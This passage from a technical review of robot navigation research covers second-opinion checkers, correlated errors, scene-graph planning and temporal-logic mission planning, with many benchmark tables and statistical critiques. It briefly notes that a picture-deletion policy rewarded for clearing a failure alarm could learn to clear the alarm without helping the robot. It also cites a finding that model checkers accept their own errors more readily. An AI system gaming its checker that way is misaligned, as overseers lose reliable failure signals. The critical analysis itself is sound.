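| Stool taken for a chair | 70.6 | 45.3 | 28.8 |
| Sink taken for a toilet | 64.8 | 42.7 | 27.1 |
| Other confusions | 46.3 | 30.2 | 19.6 |

Even with CLOSER, the robot accepted more than one in three of the sofas that the detector had flagged as beds. If a robot examines two such sofas on its way to the bed and the errors are independent, the chance that it stops at one of them is $1 - 0.646^2$, or about 58%.

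Wu and colleagues found three recurring problems in the remaining errors. The tracker sometimes jumps to a similar object next to the first, so the stored views mix two objects. Some objects stay partly hidden even from less than a metre away, and CLOSER then has to make its best guess, which happened in 9.8% of episodes. Among candidates that started as "uncertain", 19.7% of these guesses were wrong. Other objects, such as daybeds arranged as sofas, remain ambiguous from any distance.

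All of the navigation tests used short lists of everyday categories, and Wu and colleagues trained the checker on the six that HM3D and Gibson share. The VLM receives the target's name as text, so it could take any request, but the team didn't test it on HM3D-OVON. In a demonstration on a physical Unitree Go2, the checker deferred its decision while stacked blocks hid a chair and an armchair, and decided once the view was clear. Wu and colleagues report no success rate for the robot and leave tests of the approach network on physical robots to future work.

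### Accepting whatever nobody rejects

DRIVE-Nav, tested on HM3D-OVON, also uses a check with three possible answers. When its detector, SAM3, outlines a possible target, the VLM Qwen3-VL inspects up to three pictures taken during the approach. The robot accepts the object at once if the answer is "completely sure" and rejects it at once if the answer is "definitely not". If the answer is "uncertain", the VLM inspects another picture. After three pictures without a rejection, the robot accepts the object.

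Accepting a candidate by default after three uncertain answers can substantially increase wrong stops. Suppose that for each picture of a look-alike, the VLM independently answers "completely sure" 10% of the time, "uncertain" 50% and "definitely not" 40%. The VLM approves the look-alike in 17.5% of cases, and the default accepts it in another 12.5%, for a total of 30%. For a real target, with "completely sure" at 40% and "definitely not" at 10%, the default raises acceptance from 70% to 82.5%. DRIVE-Nav's rule suits a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong stops. Where wrong stops have serious consequences, a developer would probably want the robot to reject the candidate after three uncertain answers, or to ask someone.

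Gao and colleagues tested the check on all 3,000 HM3D-OVON episodes with unfamiliar categories. By itself, it raised success from 46.3% to 48.8%, the same 2.5-point gain as CLOSER on VLFM. They also had the VLM propose up to five other search phrases whenever it reported a visible target that SAM3 failed to detect. This alone raised success by 1.7 points, and the two methods together brought it to 50.2%. They don't report false stops and false rejects separately, so it is unclear how often the default acceptance let in the wrong object. They also show a humanoid robot successfully finding five kinds of target, including an elevator and a fire extinguisher, but don't report the number of attempts.

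### Checking the steps of a route

In instruction following, a robot can go wrong long before it stops, so some researchers check each step. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DV-VLN*, do this on the original Room-to-Room benchmark. A captioning model describes each available direction in words, and a language model fine-tuned from the 2023 model LLaMA-2 proposes several next moves. If the proposals disagree, the language model then tests each of them in two ways:

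- In the true-false test, it judges several times whether the move is the correct next step.
- In the masked-word test, the system hides a landmark in the instruction, such as "stairs", and the language model tries to recover the word on the assumption that the robot has made the proposed move. If the move really leads to the stairs, the missing word should be easier to guess.

The robot makes the move that passes the most tests. In one example, an instruction led through a bedroom and down some stairs. The model's first choice passed one of four true-false tests and no masked-word tests, for a score of 1. The alternative, which was correct, passed three true-false tests and four masked-word tests, for a score of 7.

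Without sampling or checks, DV-VLN succeeded in 39% of episodes. Sampling several moves and taking a majority vote gave 40%, adding the true-false test 42%, adding only the masked-word test 44%, and adding both 52%. It is odd that the tests added 2 and 4 points separately but 12 together, and the sample had only 90 episodes, so the gap between 44% and 52% is about seven episodes. The Wilson intervals for the 39% and 52% results overlap, at roughly 30% to 49% and 42% to 62%. On the full set of unfamiliar buildings, DV-VLN also scored 52%, against 40% for NavCoT, an earlier system with a similar language model and no such checks. This makes it more likely that the checks help, though the two systems may differ in other ways. The checks require 32 extra queries for a single step with four different proposals, four repetitions and one masked word.

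Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *VerNav*, go further and use the checker to choose the robot's moves. A small language model scores each available move by how strongly its output favours "yes" when prompted with whether the move helps to complete the instruction, and the robot takes the highest-scoring move. Without further training, the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded in 0.38% of episodes. Training it on good and bad moves, and then on its own runs, raised this to 39.63%. A general model's "yes" scores evidently can't be relied on as a check until the model has been trained or tested for the task. Wang and colleagues also had a much larger model summarise the situation whenever the scores for different moves were close, which added 6 to 8 points on a sample of episodes. Part of that gain may come from the larger model's ability.

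A third approach checks only the decision to stop. In *Verify then Steer*, Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied 100 failed runs by NaVIDA, a trained route-following model, and found that the model's attention often moved on to the end of the instruction even though the robot had left the route. When its attention had reached the last 5% of the instruction, the robot had covered on average 18% of the distance to the goal in failed runs, compared with 80% in successful runs. When the robot is about to stop, their checker, a small network, computes a failure score from NaVIDA's internal activity over the whole run.

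On R2R-CE, this checker caught 47% of the failures, and 84% of its alarms were correct. It scored 85 on a scale where chance is 50 and perfect separation is 100. The model's own confidence in the word "stop" scored 52, barely above chance.

Here too, detecting failures did little to repair them. NaVIDA succeeded in 61.4% of episodes, so the checker must have flagged about 18 real failures in every 100 runs. Refusing the stop and letting the robot carry on raised success by only 1.9 points, to 63.3%. Hou and colleagues then deleted between 40% and 100% of the robot's older pictures after each alarm as well, which tends to shift the model's attention back to earlier parts of the instruction. With a program that learned how much to delete, success reached 67.0%. Refusing a stop seems to help much more when something also prompts the robot to act differently.

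### Mistakes that the detector and the checker share

The case for a second opinion rests on the hope that it will be wrong at different times from the first. Let $a$ be the probability that a detector accepts a look-alike, $b$ the probability that the checker does, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two errors. The probability that both accept it is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

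If the robot's initial decision and the checker each wrongly accept a look-alike 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both accept it in 4% of cases. This rises to 12% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 20% if it is 1, because the checker then accepts every look-alike that the robot initially accepted.

The two models' errors are probably positively correlated. Both models are usually given the same pictures, taken by the same camera from the same side of the room, and both were trained on large image collections in which sofas and beds look alike. Wu and colleagues don't calculate a correlation, but their table of look-alikes suggests one, since the detector, the yes/no check and CLOSER all do worst on sofas, then stools, then sinks, then everything else.

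The overlap is greater when one model fills both roles. In DRIVE-Nav, Qwen3-VL can report that the target is visible, propose new phrases until the detector finds something, and then judge whether the detection is correct. DV-VLN uses one language model to propose moves and to test them, and it skips the tests when all proposals agree, so an error that the model makes every time is never tested. The program in *Verify then Steer* that chooses how many pictures to delete is rewarded when the checker's alarm clears, whether or not the robot has reached the goal. Over time it could learn to clear the alarm in ways that don't help the robot.

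Research outside robotics suggests that this worry is justified. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had produced each answer. They were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in leniency. Choosing a checker from another developer should help, but perhaps less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. A checker that uses different evidence, such as a depth measurement or a view from the other side of the room, may work better than a second model looking at the same picture. CLOSER's approach step provides some of this different evidence.

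CLOSER's candidate-level error rates don't assume independence, because the detector had already flagged every object in the test. But they are averages for one detector and one mixture of objects. The false-stop rate was 7.5% in new HM3D buildings, 9.8% on hard rendered views and 35.4% for sofas mistaken for beds. The design doesn't cap the rate, so it could be higher still in a place with many similar objects, such as a furniture showroom.

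*Verify then Steer* is the only one of these systems that uses conformal prediction to set its threshold with a statistical guarantee. Hou and colleagues set the threshold so that the alarm should go off in at most about 3% of successful runs. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, and the alarm missed 53% of the failures on R2R-CE. The calibration runs also came from buildings used in training. In unfamiliar buildings, the reported precision and success rate imply that the alarm went off in about 5.7% of successful runs on R2R-CE and 3.7% on RxR-CE.

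## VL-Nav and the case for symbolic maps and planners

A check such as CLOSER evaluates one candidate at a time. A robot can also keep a lasting record of what it has seen, with a separate entry for each object and room, and plan from that record. *VL-Nav* (Du, Fu et al., 2025) presents such a system, which combines a scene graph and hand-written scoring rules with a VLM and an open-vocabulary detector.

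The US defence research agency DARPA provided part of the funding. Its TIAMAT programme (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies) is based on the idea that symbols help robots adapt to new places. Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Abstraction to Reality* that places which look different often share the same meanings. Doors, for example, vary in colour, size and handle, but they all lead somewhere. A robot that plans with symbols such as "door" and "kitchen" should therefore need less retraining in a new building than one that plans with pixels. DARPA hopes this will shorten the move from simulation to reality, which now takes weeks or months, to perhaps a single day.

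The programme set out to test this hypothesis, which mostly concerns planning. A network still has to recognise an odd-looking door before the planner can use it as a door.

### From a command to a destination

Suppose someone asks a robot in an unfamiliar flat to go to the umbrella by the door. As the robot moves, VL-Nav adds the objects it detects to a scene graph of objects and rooms. Each object's entry holds its centre position, its highest detection confidence so far, a pose and the best picture of it so far.

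A VLM splits the command into "explore" and "go to" subtasks. Here it might produce "explore until you find an umbrella by a door" and then "go to that umbrella". When several objects could match, a filter picks the top few candidates and the VLM chooses among them. The VLM then has fewer objects to compare in a large building, but it can't choose an umbrella that the filter left out. If the right object makes the shortlist 90% of the time and the VLM picks it in 90% of those cases, the robot selects it 81% of the time. Du and colleagues don't report the length of the shortlist or how often it contains the right object.

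While exploring, the robot can head for either a frontier or a possible sighting of the target, which becomes a destination once the detector's confidence passes a threshold. Du and colleagues compare pursuing a possible sighting to the way a person who glimpses something promising walks over to check. In one trial, the command was "Go to the tall white trash bin", and the detector gave a tall bin a confidence of 0.98 and a shorter one beside it 0.48.

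The program considers frontiers only if there is no valid sighting left to visit, so the robot will check a doubtful umbrella just above the threshold before even the most promising unexplored doorway. This wastes little time in a small flat, but in a building full of umbrella-like objects, the robot could spend much of its time on detours.

Ordinary path-planning software then drives the robot to the chosen place and replans around new obstacles. If the robot stays still for too long, the system drops the goal and picks another.

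### Scoring two frontiers

When there are no sightings to visit, VL-Nav gives each frontier $g$ the score

$$S(g) = \frac{w_d}{1+d(g)} + w_s\,V(g)\,U(g), \qquad U(g) = 1 - e^{-\lambda r(g)}.$$

$d(g)$ is the straight-line distance to the frontier in metres, and $V(g)$ measures how well the view in that direction matches the command. A local search spreads out from the frontier, and $r(g)$ is the ratio of unknown cells to the map cells it visits. The constants $w_d$, $w_s$ and $\lambda$ set how much each part matters, but Du and colleagues don't give their values.

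The semantic part comes from detections in the camera image:

$$V(g) = \cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi\,\Delta}{\varphi}\right)\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta-\mu_k}{\sigma}\right)^2\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the angle between the robot's heading and the frontier, $\varphi$ is the camera's field of view, $\mu_k$ is the direction of detection $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is a weight based on its confidence. The cosine factor reduces the score towards the edges of the picture, as in VLFM. The spread $\sigma$ is fixed at 0.1, which is about 6 degrees if the angles are in radians. A detection 17 degrees away from a frontier then adds only about 1% of its weight, so each detection affects a narrow cone of directions.

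For an example with invented numbers, let $w_d = w_s = 1$ and $\lambda = 3$. Frontier A is 2 m away, matches the command poorly ($V = 0.2$) and has a modest amount of unknown space behind it ($r = 0.3$). Frontier B is 6 m away, with $V = 0.8$ and $r = 0.6$.

$$S(A) = \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.2 \times 0.593 = 0.45, \qquad S(B) = \tfrac{1}{7} + 0.8 \times 0.835 = 0.81.$$

The robot crosses the room to B. If the developer triples the weight on distance, A scores 1.12 and B 1.10, so the robot goes to A instead. The rule is easy to read, but its behaviour depends heavily on hand-chosen constants. Du and colleagues list manually set thresholds as a limitation because they may not carry over to other environments.

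In the formula, unknown space multiplies only the semantic term, so if the detector finds nothing related to the command, $V$ is zero everywhere and the robot heads for the nearest frontier, however little unknown space lies behind it. VL-Nav's program also fixes $V$ when it first detects a frontier and afterwards updates only the distance and the unknown space, so a poor first look at a frontier seems to stay in its score. VLFM instead averages repeated looks at the same spot, which helped it considerably.

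### The DARPA tasks

Du and colleagues tested VL-Nav in simulation on navigation tasks from the TIAMAT challenge. They used four scenes, with eight tasks per scene and three trials per task. Success rates across scenes ranged from 75.0% (18 of 24 trials) to 87.5% (21 of 24).

The Wilson intervals for 18 out of 24 (55% to 88%) and 21 out of 24 (69% to 96%) overlap, so the scenes may not differ in difficulty. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the three trials of each task share the same command, building and target, and a robot that misreads a command once will probably misread it again. In the extreme case where all three trials of a task always have the same result, 18 out of 24 is equivalent to 6 out of 8, and the interval widens to 41% to 93%.

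The challenge organisers planned to score entries differently. Under the plan Noorani and colleagues published in March 2025, each team would get an hour to explore unseen indoor and outdoor scenes in simulation, with a sample prompt. The organisers would then give the system one new prompt for each scene and grade that single run. The likely measures included running time, the accuracy of reported object positions, and how similar in meaning the objects found were to those requested, so a mug might earn partial credit when the prompt asked for a wine glass. VL-Nav's success rates, which are its designers' own results on TIAMAT tasks, therefore don't correspond to the planned official score.

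The comparison with other systems is weak too. The baselines were built to find a single named target, while VL-Nav has a planner that splits a command into parts. If VL-Nav did much better than them on commands with several parts, that would show that splitting helps, but not that a symbolic planner splits commands better than, say, a general model working directly from the images.

The plan's second phase moves to a physical Unitree Go2 in an undisclosed place, with eight hours of practice and a matching simulation. If the organisers run it that way, it would measure how far scores fall from simulation to reality, which few of the physical studies so far have.

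### Four real environments

The physical tests used a four-wheeled rover with a laser scanner and a small onboard computer. Targets included "a man in gray" and a "tall white board". Du and colleagues compared the full system with two other systems and with two reduced versions of itself, one that could not head for possible sightings and one without the distance and unknown-space terms. The table shows success rates in percent and adds the unweighted mean of the four environments.

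| System | Hallway | Office | Apartment | Outdoors | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-frontier style exploration | 40.0 | 41.7 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 42.7 |
| VLFM, with a lighter detector | 53.3 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 59.9 |
| VL-Nav without sightings | 66.7 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 55.6 | 69.0 |
| VL-Nav without distance and unknown space | 73.3 | 86.3 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 70.5 |
| Full VL-Nav | 86.7 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 77.8 | 86.3 |

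The paper's headline figure of 86.3% is this plain mean, which gives the apartment as much weight as the hallway even if it had fewer trials. The claimed 44.15% improvement over earlier methods is relative to VLFM's mean, and the lead is about 26 percentage points. The test also used a modified VLFM, in which the team replaced BLIP-2 with the detector YOLO-World because BLIP-2 was too heavy for the onboard computer.

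Taken at face value, the ablations suggest that both parts matter. Removing the sightings lowers performance by 17 points on average, and removing distance and unknown space lowers it by 16.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials, which the paper gives only as three to five per task. Almost every entry in the table is consistent with 15 trials in the hallway, 12 in the office and 9 in each of the other two places. If those counts are right, the full system succeeded in 39 of 45 trials (Wilson interval 74% to 94%) and VLFM in 27 of 45 (45% to 73%). VL-Nav's lead over this version of VLFM is probably real, though counting repeats of the same task as separate trials again overstates the amount of evidence. The ablation results are much less certain. Outdoors, for example, the gap between 77.8% and 55.6% would be a difference of two trials out of nine.

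Two of the ablation figures don't fit any small number of trials. The office figure without distance and unknown space, 86.3%, requires at least 51 trials, and the apartment's 70.2% requires at least 47. The office figure equals the headline mean, so someone may have copied it into the wrong cell. An earlier version of the paper gives an SPL of 0.573 for the outdoor runs without sightings, where the success rate was 55.6%. SPL can't exceed the success rate, because a successful episode adds at most 1 to the sum. These are probably clerical errors, and the full system's rates look consistent, but the errors make the smaller differences hard to trust.

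The earlier version reports the same mean, range of success rates and two odd entries, but it describes a system that has no scene graph and does not split commands into subtasks. The physical results are therefore evidence for the scoring rule and for approaching possible sightings, but very weak evidence for the scene graph, the most symbolic part of the current design. In that version, Du and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot struggled with spatial descriptions that refer to hidden objects, and leave instructions with several steps to future work.

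### When a wrong label enters the graph

A scene graph makes errors easier to find. If the robot stops at a folded parasol, an engineer can open its entry, see the label "umbrella", check the confidence and look at the stored picture. The graph also lets the robot return to something it passed ten minutes ago without searching again.

But in VL-Nav the symbols only guide the robot and record what it has found, and they don't guarantee anything about where it stops. If the detector labels the parasol an umbrella, that label enters the graph as a fact, and every later step relies on it. A wrong room label would similarly misdirect the robot in any subtask that depends on the room.

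Keeping the highest confidence for each object can make this worse over time. Suppose each look at the parasol has an independent 10% chance of producing a convincing "umbrella" score. After ten looks, the chance of at least one such score is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The unconvincing looks are evidence against the umbrella, but a record that keeps only the maximum discards them. CLOSER instead weighs several views together. VL-Nav's VLM may still reject the parasol when it chooses among the shortlisted candidates, but that protection depends on the VLM's judgement and has the error rates of such checks.

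Du and colleagues don't claim a bound on false stops. That would require information the graph doesn't supply, such as a measured error rate for its labels in buildings like the one where the robot is used.

### Strong models in fixed workflows

VL-Nav's hand-written program controls when the VLM runs and how its output is used, so VL-Nav is probably a workflow in Zhou and colleagues' classification. Their newest experiments test whether strong models benefit from that kind of structure.

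They ran two published workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, with seven current models on the same 100 R2R-CE episodes. In SmartWay, a trained network proposes points the robot could walk to, the model selects one, and the system can backtrack. O2C-Nav also combines a model with proposed points in a fixed sequence. The table compares these workflows' success rates, in percent, with those of the same models choosing their own actions through the camera and movement functions.

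| Model | Chooses its own actions | In SmartWay | In O2C-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 38 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 49 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 | 56.7 | 45 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.7 | 52 | 61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | 59 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 65 | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 62 | 62 |

The two weakest models do about as well or slightly better inside a workflow than without one, while the four strongest all do worse, by 4 to 21 points. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, since each workflow result comes from 100 episodes, but the pattern is the same in both workflows.

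Most of the loss seems to come from parts of SmartWay's workflow other than the proposed points, even though those points limit where the robot can go. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed single steps and made the models move only between points from the kind of predictor that SmartWay uses, but let them decide when to look, move and stop. GPT-5.5 reached 67% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 83.7%, compared with 49% and 65% inside SmartWay. The rest of the workflow includes the fixed order of operations, the prompts and how much of the history the model sees, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

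The same restriction helps weak models most. It raised Qwen 3.5 4B from 5% to 43%, as described earlier, and the slightly larger Qwen 3.5 9B from 7% to 44%. GPT-5.5 gained 21 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 10, while the four strongest Claude models changed by two points at most. The restriction may not explain the whole gain, because the models also received pictures in four directions instead of one, and the predictor is itself a trained navigation network.

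### Maps that the model can consult

The model got its strongest results with optional tools. In one setting, it could use both single steps and proposed points. In another, it also had mapping tools built on ORB-SLAM3, a program that estimates the robot's position and builds a map from colour and depth images. The model could ask for its position, view the map, review its path, or preview a route to a point without moving. It could also drop a marker with a name such as "kitchen" or "blue door", which appeared on every later map.

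| Model | Single steps | Proposed points only | Both | Both, with mapping tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0 | 59 | 51 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 69 | 77 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7 | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 81 | 83 | 86 |

Four of the five models did best with all the tools available. Haiku 5.5, the weakest, did best when it had to use the proposed points. Only the Opus 5.5 row and the first column average three runs, so differences of one or two points mean little, and their consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any one. For Opus 5.5, the full set of tools took about as long and cost about as much as single steps alone, because longer moves saved roughly as much time as the mapping added.

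Those named markers make the map a small symbolic record with the same weakness as VL-Nav's graph. If the model marks a utility room as "kitchen", the map shows a kitchen there until the model moves the marker. But Opus 5.5 can choose when to rely on the map, and can go by the camera if it shows something different. In a fixed workflow, the program controls which evidence the model receives and when.

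For a developer who only wants more successful episodes, these results favour giving a strong model optional symbolic tools and giving a small model that runs on the robot a more restrictive structure. But the results come from route following, and Zhou and colleagues tested neither the workflows nor the extra tools on open-vocabulary object search. VL-Nav's graph may be more useful there, because the robot has more to remember during a long search.

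The results also don't measure how much safety restrictions would reduce success, because neither SmartWay nor O2C-Nav was designed to stop a robot from entering a forbidden room or accepting the wrong umbrella. A hospital might accept a 17-point loss in success for a firm limit on where the robot goes, but these workflows would lower success without providing that limit. The closest thing to a safety filter in the study is the rule that every move must end at one of at most five proposed points, and it lowered the strong models' success by almost nothing. A planner that removes forbidden destinations from such a list would restrict the robot in a similar way, so it might reduce success only a little as long as permitted routes to the goal remain. The study didn't test such a planner.

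## What temporal logic can prove about an instruction

A planner can remove forbidden destinations from a list only if someone has stated exactly which are forbidden and when. Everyday language is often vague about both, but a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is exact, and an ordinary program can check any plan against it. *ViTL* (Liang, Dai and Vasile, 2026) uses LTL formulas to direct a robot that must find several objects in an unfamiliar building.

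### "A chair or a couch, then a TV" as a formula

ViTL only moves the robot, so it treats every verb in a command as "reach". A command to clean a chair or a couch and then turn on the TV becomes "reach a chair or a couch, then a TV".

An LTL formula describes a sequence of steps, with certain basic statements true at each one. In ViTL, the statement "chair" is true at the step when the robot reaches a chair. Formulas join such statements with $\land$ (and), $\lor$ (or) and $\neg$ (not), and add operators for time:

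- $\Diamond a$ ("eventually"): $a$ is true now or at some later step.
- $\Box a$ ("always"): $a$ is true now and at every later step.
- $a\ \mathcal{U}\ b$ ("until"): $b$ becomes true now or later, and $a$ is true at every step before that.

A fourth operator, "next", refers to the following step. It is of little use in a search, because nobody knows in advance how many steps the search will take. The command becomes

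$$\varphi = \Diamond\big((\text{chair} \lor \text{couch}) \land \Diamond\,\text{tv}\big).$$

The second $\Diamond$ is inside the outer brackets, so the robot has to visit the TV after the chair or couch. The formula $\Diamond(\text{chair} \lor \text{couch}) \land \Diamond\,\text{tv}$ would allow any order. The nested version still allows an earlier visit to the TV, so a robot that goes to a TV, a chair and a TV again satisfies it. Keeping the robot away from the TV until it reaches a chair or couch requires adding $\neg\text{tv}\ \mathcal{U}\ (\text{chair} \lor \text{couch})$.

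A standard program then converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks how much of the mission the robot has completed. This one has three states:

| State | After reaching a chair or couch | After reaching a TV |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$: nothing done yet | move to $s_1$ | stay in $s_0$ |
| $s_1$: chair or couch done | stay in $s_1$ | move to $s_f$ |
| $s_f$: mission complete | – | – |

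*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) notes that every LTL formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it. Any path through this automaton from the initial state $s_0$ to the accepting state $s_f$ is therefore a correct order of visits, which makes a proof possible.

The grammar that Liang and colleagues give for ViTL has no "always" operator, so a ban has to take a form such as "not the bedroom until the TV". That ban no longer applies once the robot reaches the TV.

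### How ViTL picks the next target

Each transition in the automaton corresponds to reaching one kind of object. ViTL gives each transition a weight, which is 1 by default, much less than 1 if the detector has already found the object, and much more than 1 if the robot has tried to reach the object and failed. ViTL then computes the path with the lowest total weight from the current state to the accepting state, and the first transition on that path gives the next target.

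Liang and colleagues don't state the low and high costs, so this example uses 0.1 and 100. At the start, the chair route and the couch route both cost 2, and the robot begins looking for a chair. When the detector reports a couch on the way, the cost of the couch route drops to 1.1 and the robot switches to it. If something blocks the way to the couch, that cost rises to 101 and the robot goes back to looking for a chair. If the robot later fails to reach the TV, every remaining path costs at least 100, and ViTL declares the mission impossible. ViTL also rejects a contradictory command before the robot moves, because the automaton for such a command has no path to an accepting state.

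These costs do not include distance. Reaching a couch at the far end of the building has the same cost as reaching one two metres away, so the robot may have to travel a long way to follow the shortest path through the automaton.

ViTL searches for each object much as OpenFrontier does, but it also lets the VLM choose to explore elsewhere and keeps a separate map of scores for every object in the command. It updates all the maps with each picture, so looking for a chair also helps the robot find the TV.

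### Two thousand generated commands

To test the planner, Liang and colleagues generated 2,000 commands from templates, with up to six targets, alternative ways to complete the command and "until" rules. They compared ViTL with a baseline in which GPT-5.2 chose each target. At every decision, GPT-5.2 received the command and lists of the objects seen, reached and failed, and returned the next target or "DONE". ViTL used GPT-5.2 only once per command, to write the formula.

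This test used a simple program to simulate the navigator, so neither planner controlled a robot. The simulated navigator always reached an object it had already seen. Otherwise, it found the intended target with a fixed probability or came across a different object. That probability ranged from 10% to 100% across the test.

GPT-5.2 translated 1,906 commands correctly (95.3%), and ViTL completed all of those missions at every setting. The baseline completed 88.3%, with little change between settings, which suggests that its failures came from reasoning errors rather than unlucky searches. The Wilson intervals are 94% to 96% for ViTL and 87% to 90% for the baseline, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

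The perfect score after a correct translation follows from the set-up. In the simulation, missing objects eventually turn up, the detector never mislabels anything, and the robot always reaches what it has seen, so a program that follows the transitions to an accepting state must finish. The 95.3% is more informative, but it probably overstates how well the translator would handle everyday speech, because Liang and colleagues generated each command from the formula they used to mark the answer. A sentence such as "do not reach a tv until a bed is reached" is already close to a formula, and few people talk like that at home. GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the strongest models. A newer one might break fewer rules when choosing targets itself, though it would presumably translate better too.

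Liang and colleagues also ran both planners with the real navigator, in two simulated buildings where it found single objects nearly 90% of the time. In 50 episodes that both planners completed, ViTL's paths averaged 25.45 m and the baseline's averaged 30.05 m. The researchers don't report how many missions either planner completed there.

### Three targets in a row

The proof covers the order of the visits, and the robot still has to find each object. ViTL's navigator found 54.1% of its targets in 2,000 single-object episodes on HM3D, using an open model called LLaVA-NeXT-34B. (Liang and colleagues call the set HM3D v2, but its size and VLFM's score of 52.4% on it match the first edition.) If a mission has $k$ targets in order, each search succeeds independently with probability $s$, and the formula is correct with probability $t$, then

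$$P(\text{mission succeeds}) = t\,s^k.$$

If the formula is correct and each search succeeds independently, a robot that finds each target 54.1% of the time would complete about 16% of three-target missions and 2.5% of six-target missions. At 90% per target, it would complete 73% and 53%. To complete 90% of three-target missions, it would need to find each target about 96.5% of the time.

By the same formula, at 54.1% success per target, replacing the language model planner (88.3%) with ViTL (95.3%) raises success on three-target missions by only about one percentage point, from 14% to 15%. At 90% per target, the gain is five points, so logic becomes more useful as recognition and search improve.

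Success rates don't always multiply like this. Salanova, Morilla and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments*, tested a similar design in simulated homes, with a VLM that names objects freely. Their robot completed 29 of 36 single-object missions (80.6%) and 28 of 36 missions with three objects in order (77.8%). If the searches had been independent, the robot would have completed about 52% of the three-object missions, which is below the Wilson interval of 62% to 88% for the observed rate. A robot that maps everything it passes may already have seen the second object while looking for the first, and failures may cluster in a few difficult homes. However, each mission type was tested in only four homes, and in a smaller test the same system completed all 15 single-object missions but only 9 of 15 with three objects. Multiplying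 the single-object success rates gives a reasonable first estimate, but it may be too pessimistic.

### What counts as reaching, and as entering

ViTL's automaton advances when the navigator reports that it has reached a target. If the detector labels a bed as a couch and the robot stops there, the automaton moves to $s_1$ and the robot sets off for the TV. From then on, the robot's record satisfies the formula but its actual route doesn't. A false reject can also make a mission fail. If the robot fails to recognise the only TV and ViTL marks it as unreachable, the planner classifies the command as impossible.

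A command that allows an alternative, such as "go to the chair or the couch", protects against some failures. If the robot detects that it has failed to reach the chair, it can still try the couch. But if it stops in the wrong place and registers that as reaching the chair, it won't go on to the couch.

The gap is larger for bans, because ViTL applies its rules only to targets that the robot reaches, so driving through a place without stopping doesn't count as a violation. Under the rule "not the bedroom until the TV", the robot may cross the bedroom on its way to the TV. That is harmless if the owner only wanted to postpone a chore, but not if someone is asleep there. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar A.R. and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule that counts being close to an object as a visit, but its planner sometimes found no valid route because the way to the first goal led past a later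 one.

Salanova and colleagues use the stricter kind of ban. A required visit counts after the robot has stayed within 0.75 m of the object for five seconds, but coming that close to a forbidden object is an immediate violation. They scored every mission against the objects' true positions, while the robot had only its own map. The table gives success rates in percent for 36 missions of each type. The first method uses VLFM to search for every object and then plans. The second, Percep-LTL, adapts *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (2020) to look for the object it currently needs. The new method searches and carries out the mission at the same time.

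| Mission | Search, then plan | Percep-LTL | New method | Failures of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 83.3 | 83.3 | 80.6 | 7 failed searches |
| Three in order | 69.4 | 80.6 | 77.8 | 8 failed searches |
| Two in order, one forbidden | 19.4 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 6 failed searches, 1 violation |
| Two ordered pairs | 27.8 | 58.3 | 63.9 | 13 failed searches |
| One of two pairs, each with a ban | 38.9 | 61.1 | 72.2 | 9 failed searches, 1 violation |

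A planner with the true map completed all 180 missions. The new method, using the robot's own map, completed 135, and 43 of its 45 failures were failed searches. It never visited objects in the wrong order, and it broke a ban in 2 of the 72 missions that had one (Wilson interval about 1% to 10%). In those two cases, the forbidden object wasn't on the robot's map yet, so the planner couldn't plan around it.

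The first method applies the formula only to the final plan. It broke the ban in 19 of the 36 missions with one forbidden object, because the robot explored the home without regard to the rule before planning. Signal temporal logic can state rules about measured distance and speed directly, but it too requires the object's location.

### A case in which the printed formula reverses the verdict

Liang and colleagues illustrate the baseline's errors with two of the generated commands. The first offers three ways to finish:

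- a toilet and then a bed
- a couch and then a chair
- a potted plant and then a TV

It also has three rules that forbid the robot from going to a TV before a bed, a toilet before a couch, or a couch before a TV. ViTL chose a bed, a plant and then a TV. The language model chose a TV, a bed, a couch and then a chair. Liang and colleagues count this as a failure because it reached the TV before the bed, which is clearly the right reading of the English command.

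The printed formula is

$$\begin{aligned}&\Diamond(\text{toilet}\land\Diamond\text{bed})\lor\Diamond(\text{couch}\land\Diamond\text{chair})\lor\Diamond(\text{plant}\land\Diamond\text{tv})\\&\quad\land(\neg\text{tv}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{bed})\land(\neg\text{toilet}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{couch})\land(\neg\text{couch}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{tv}).\end{aligned}$$

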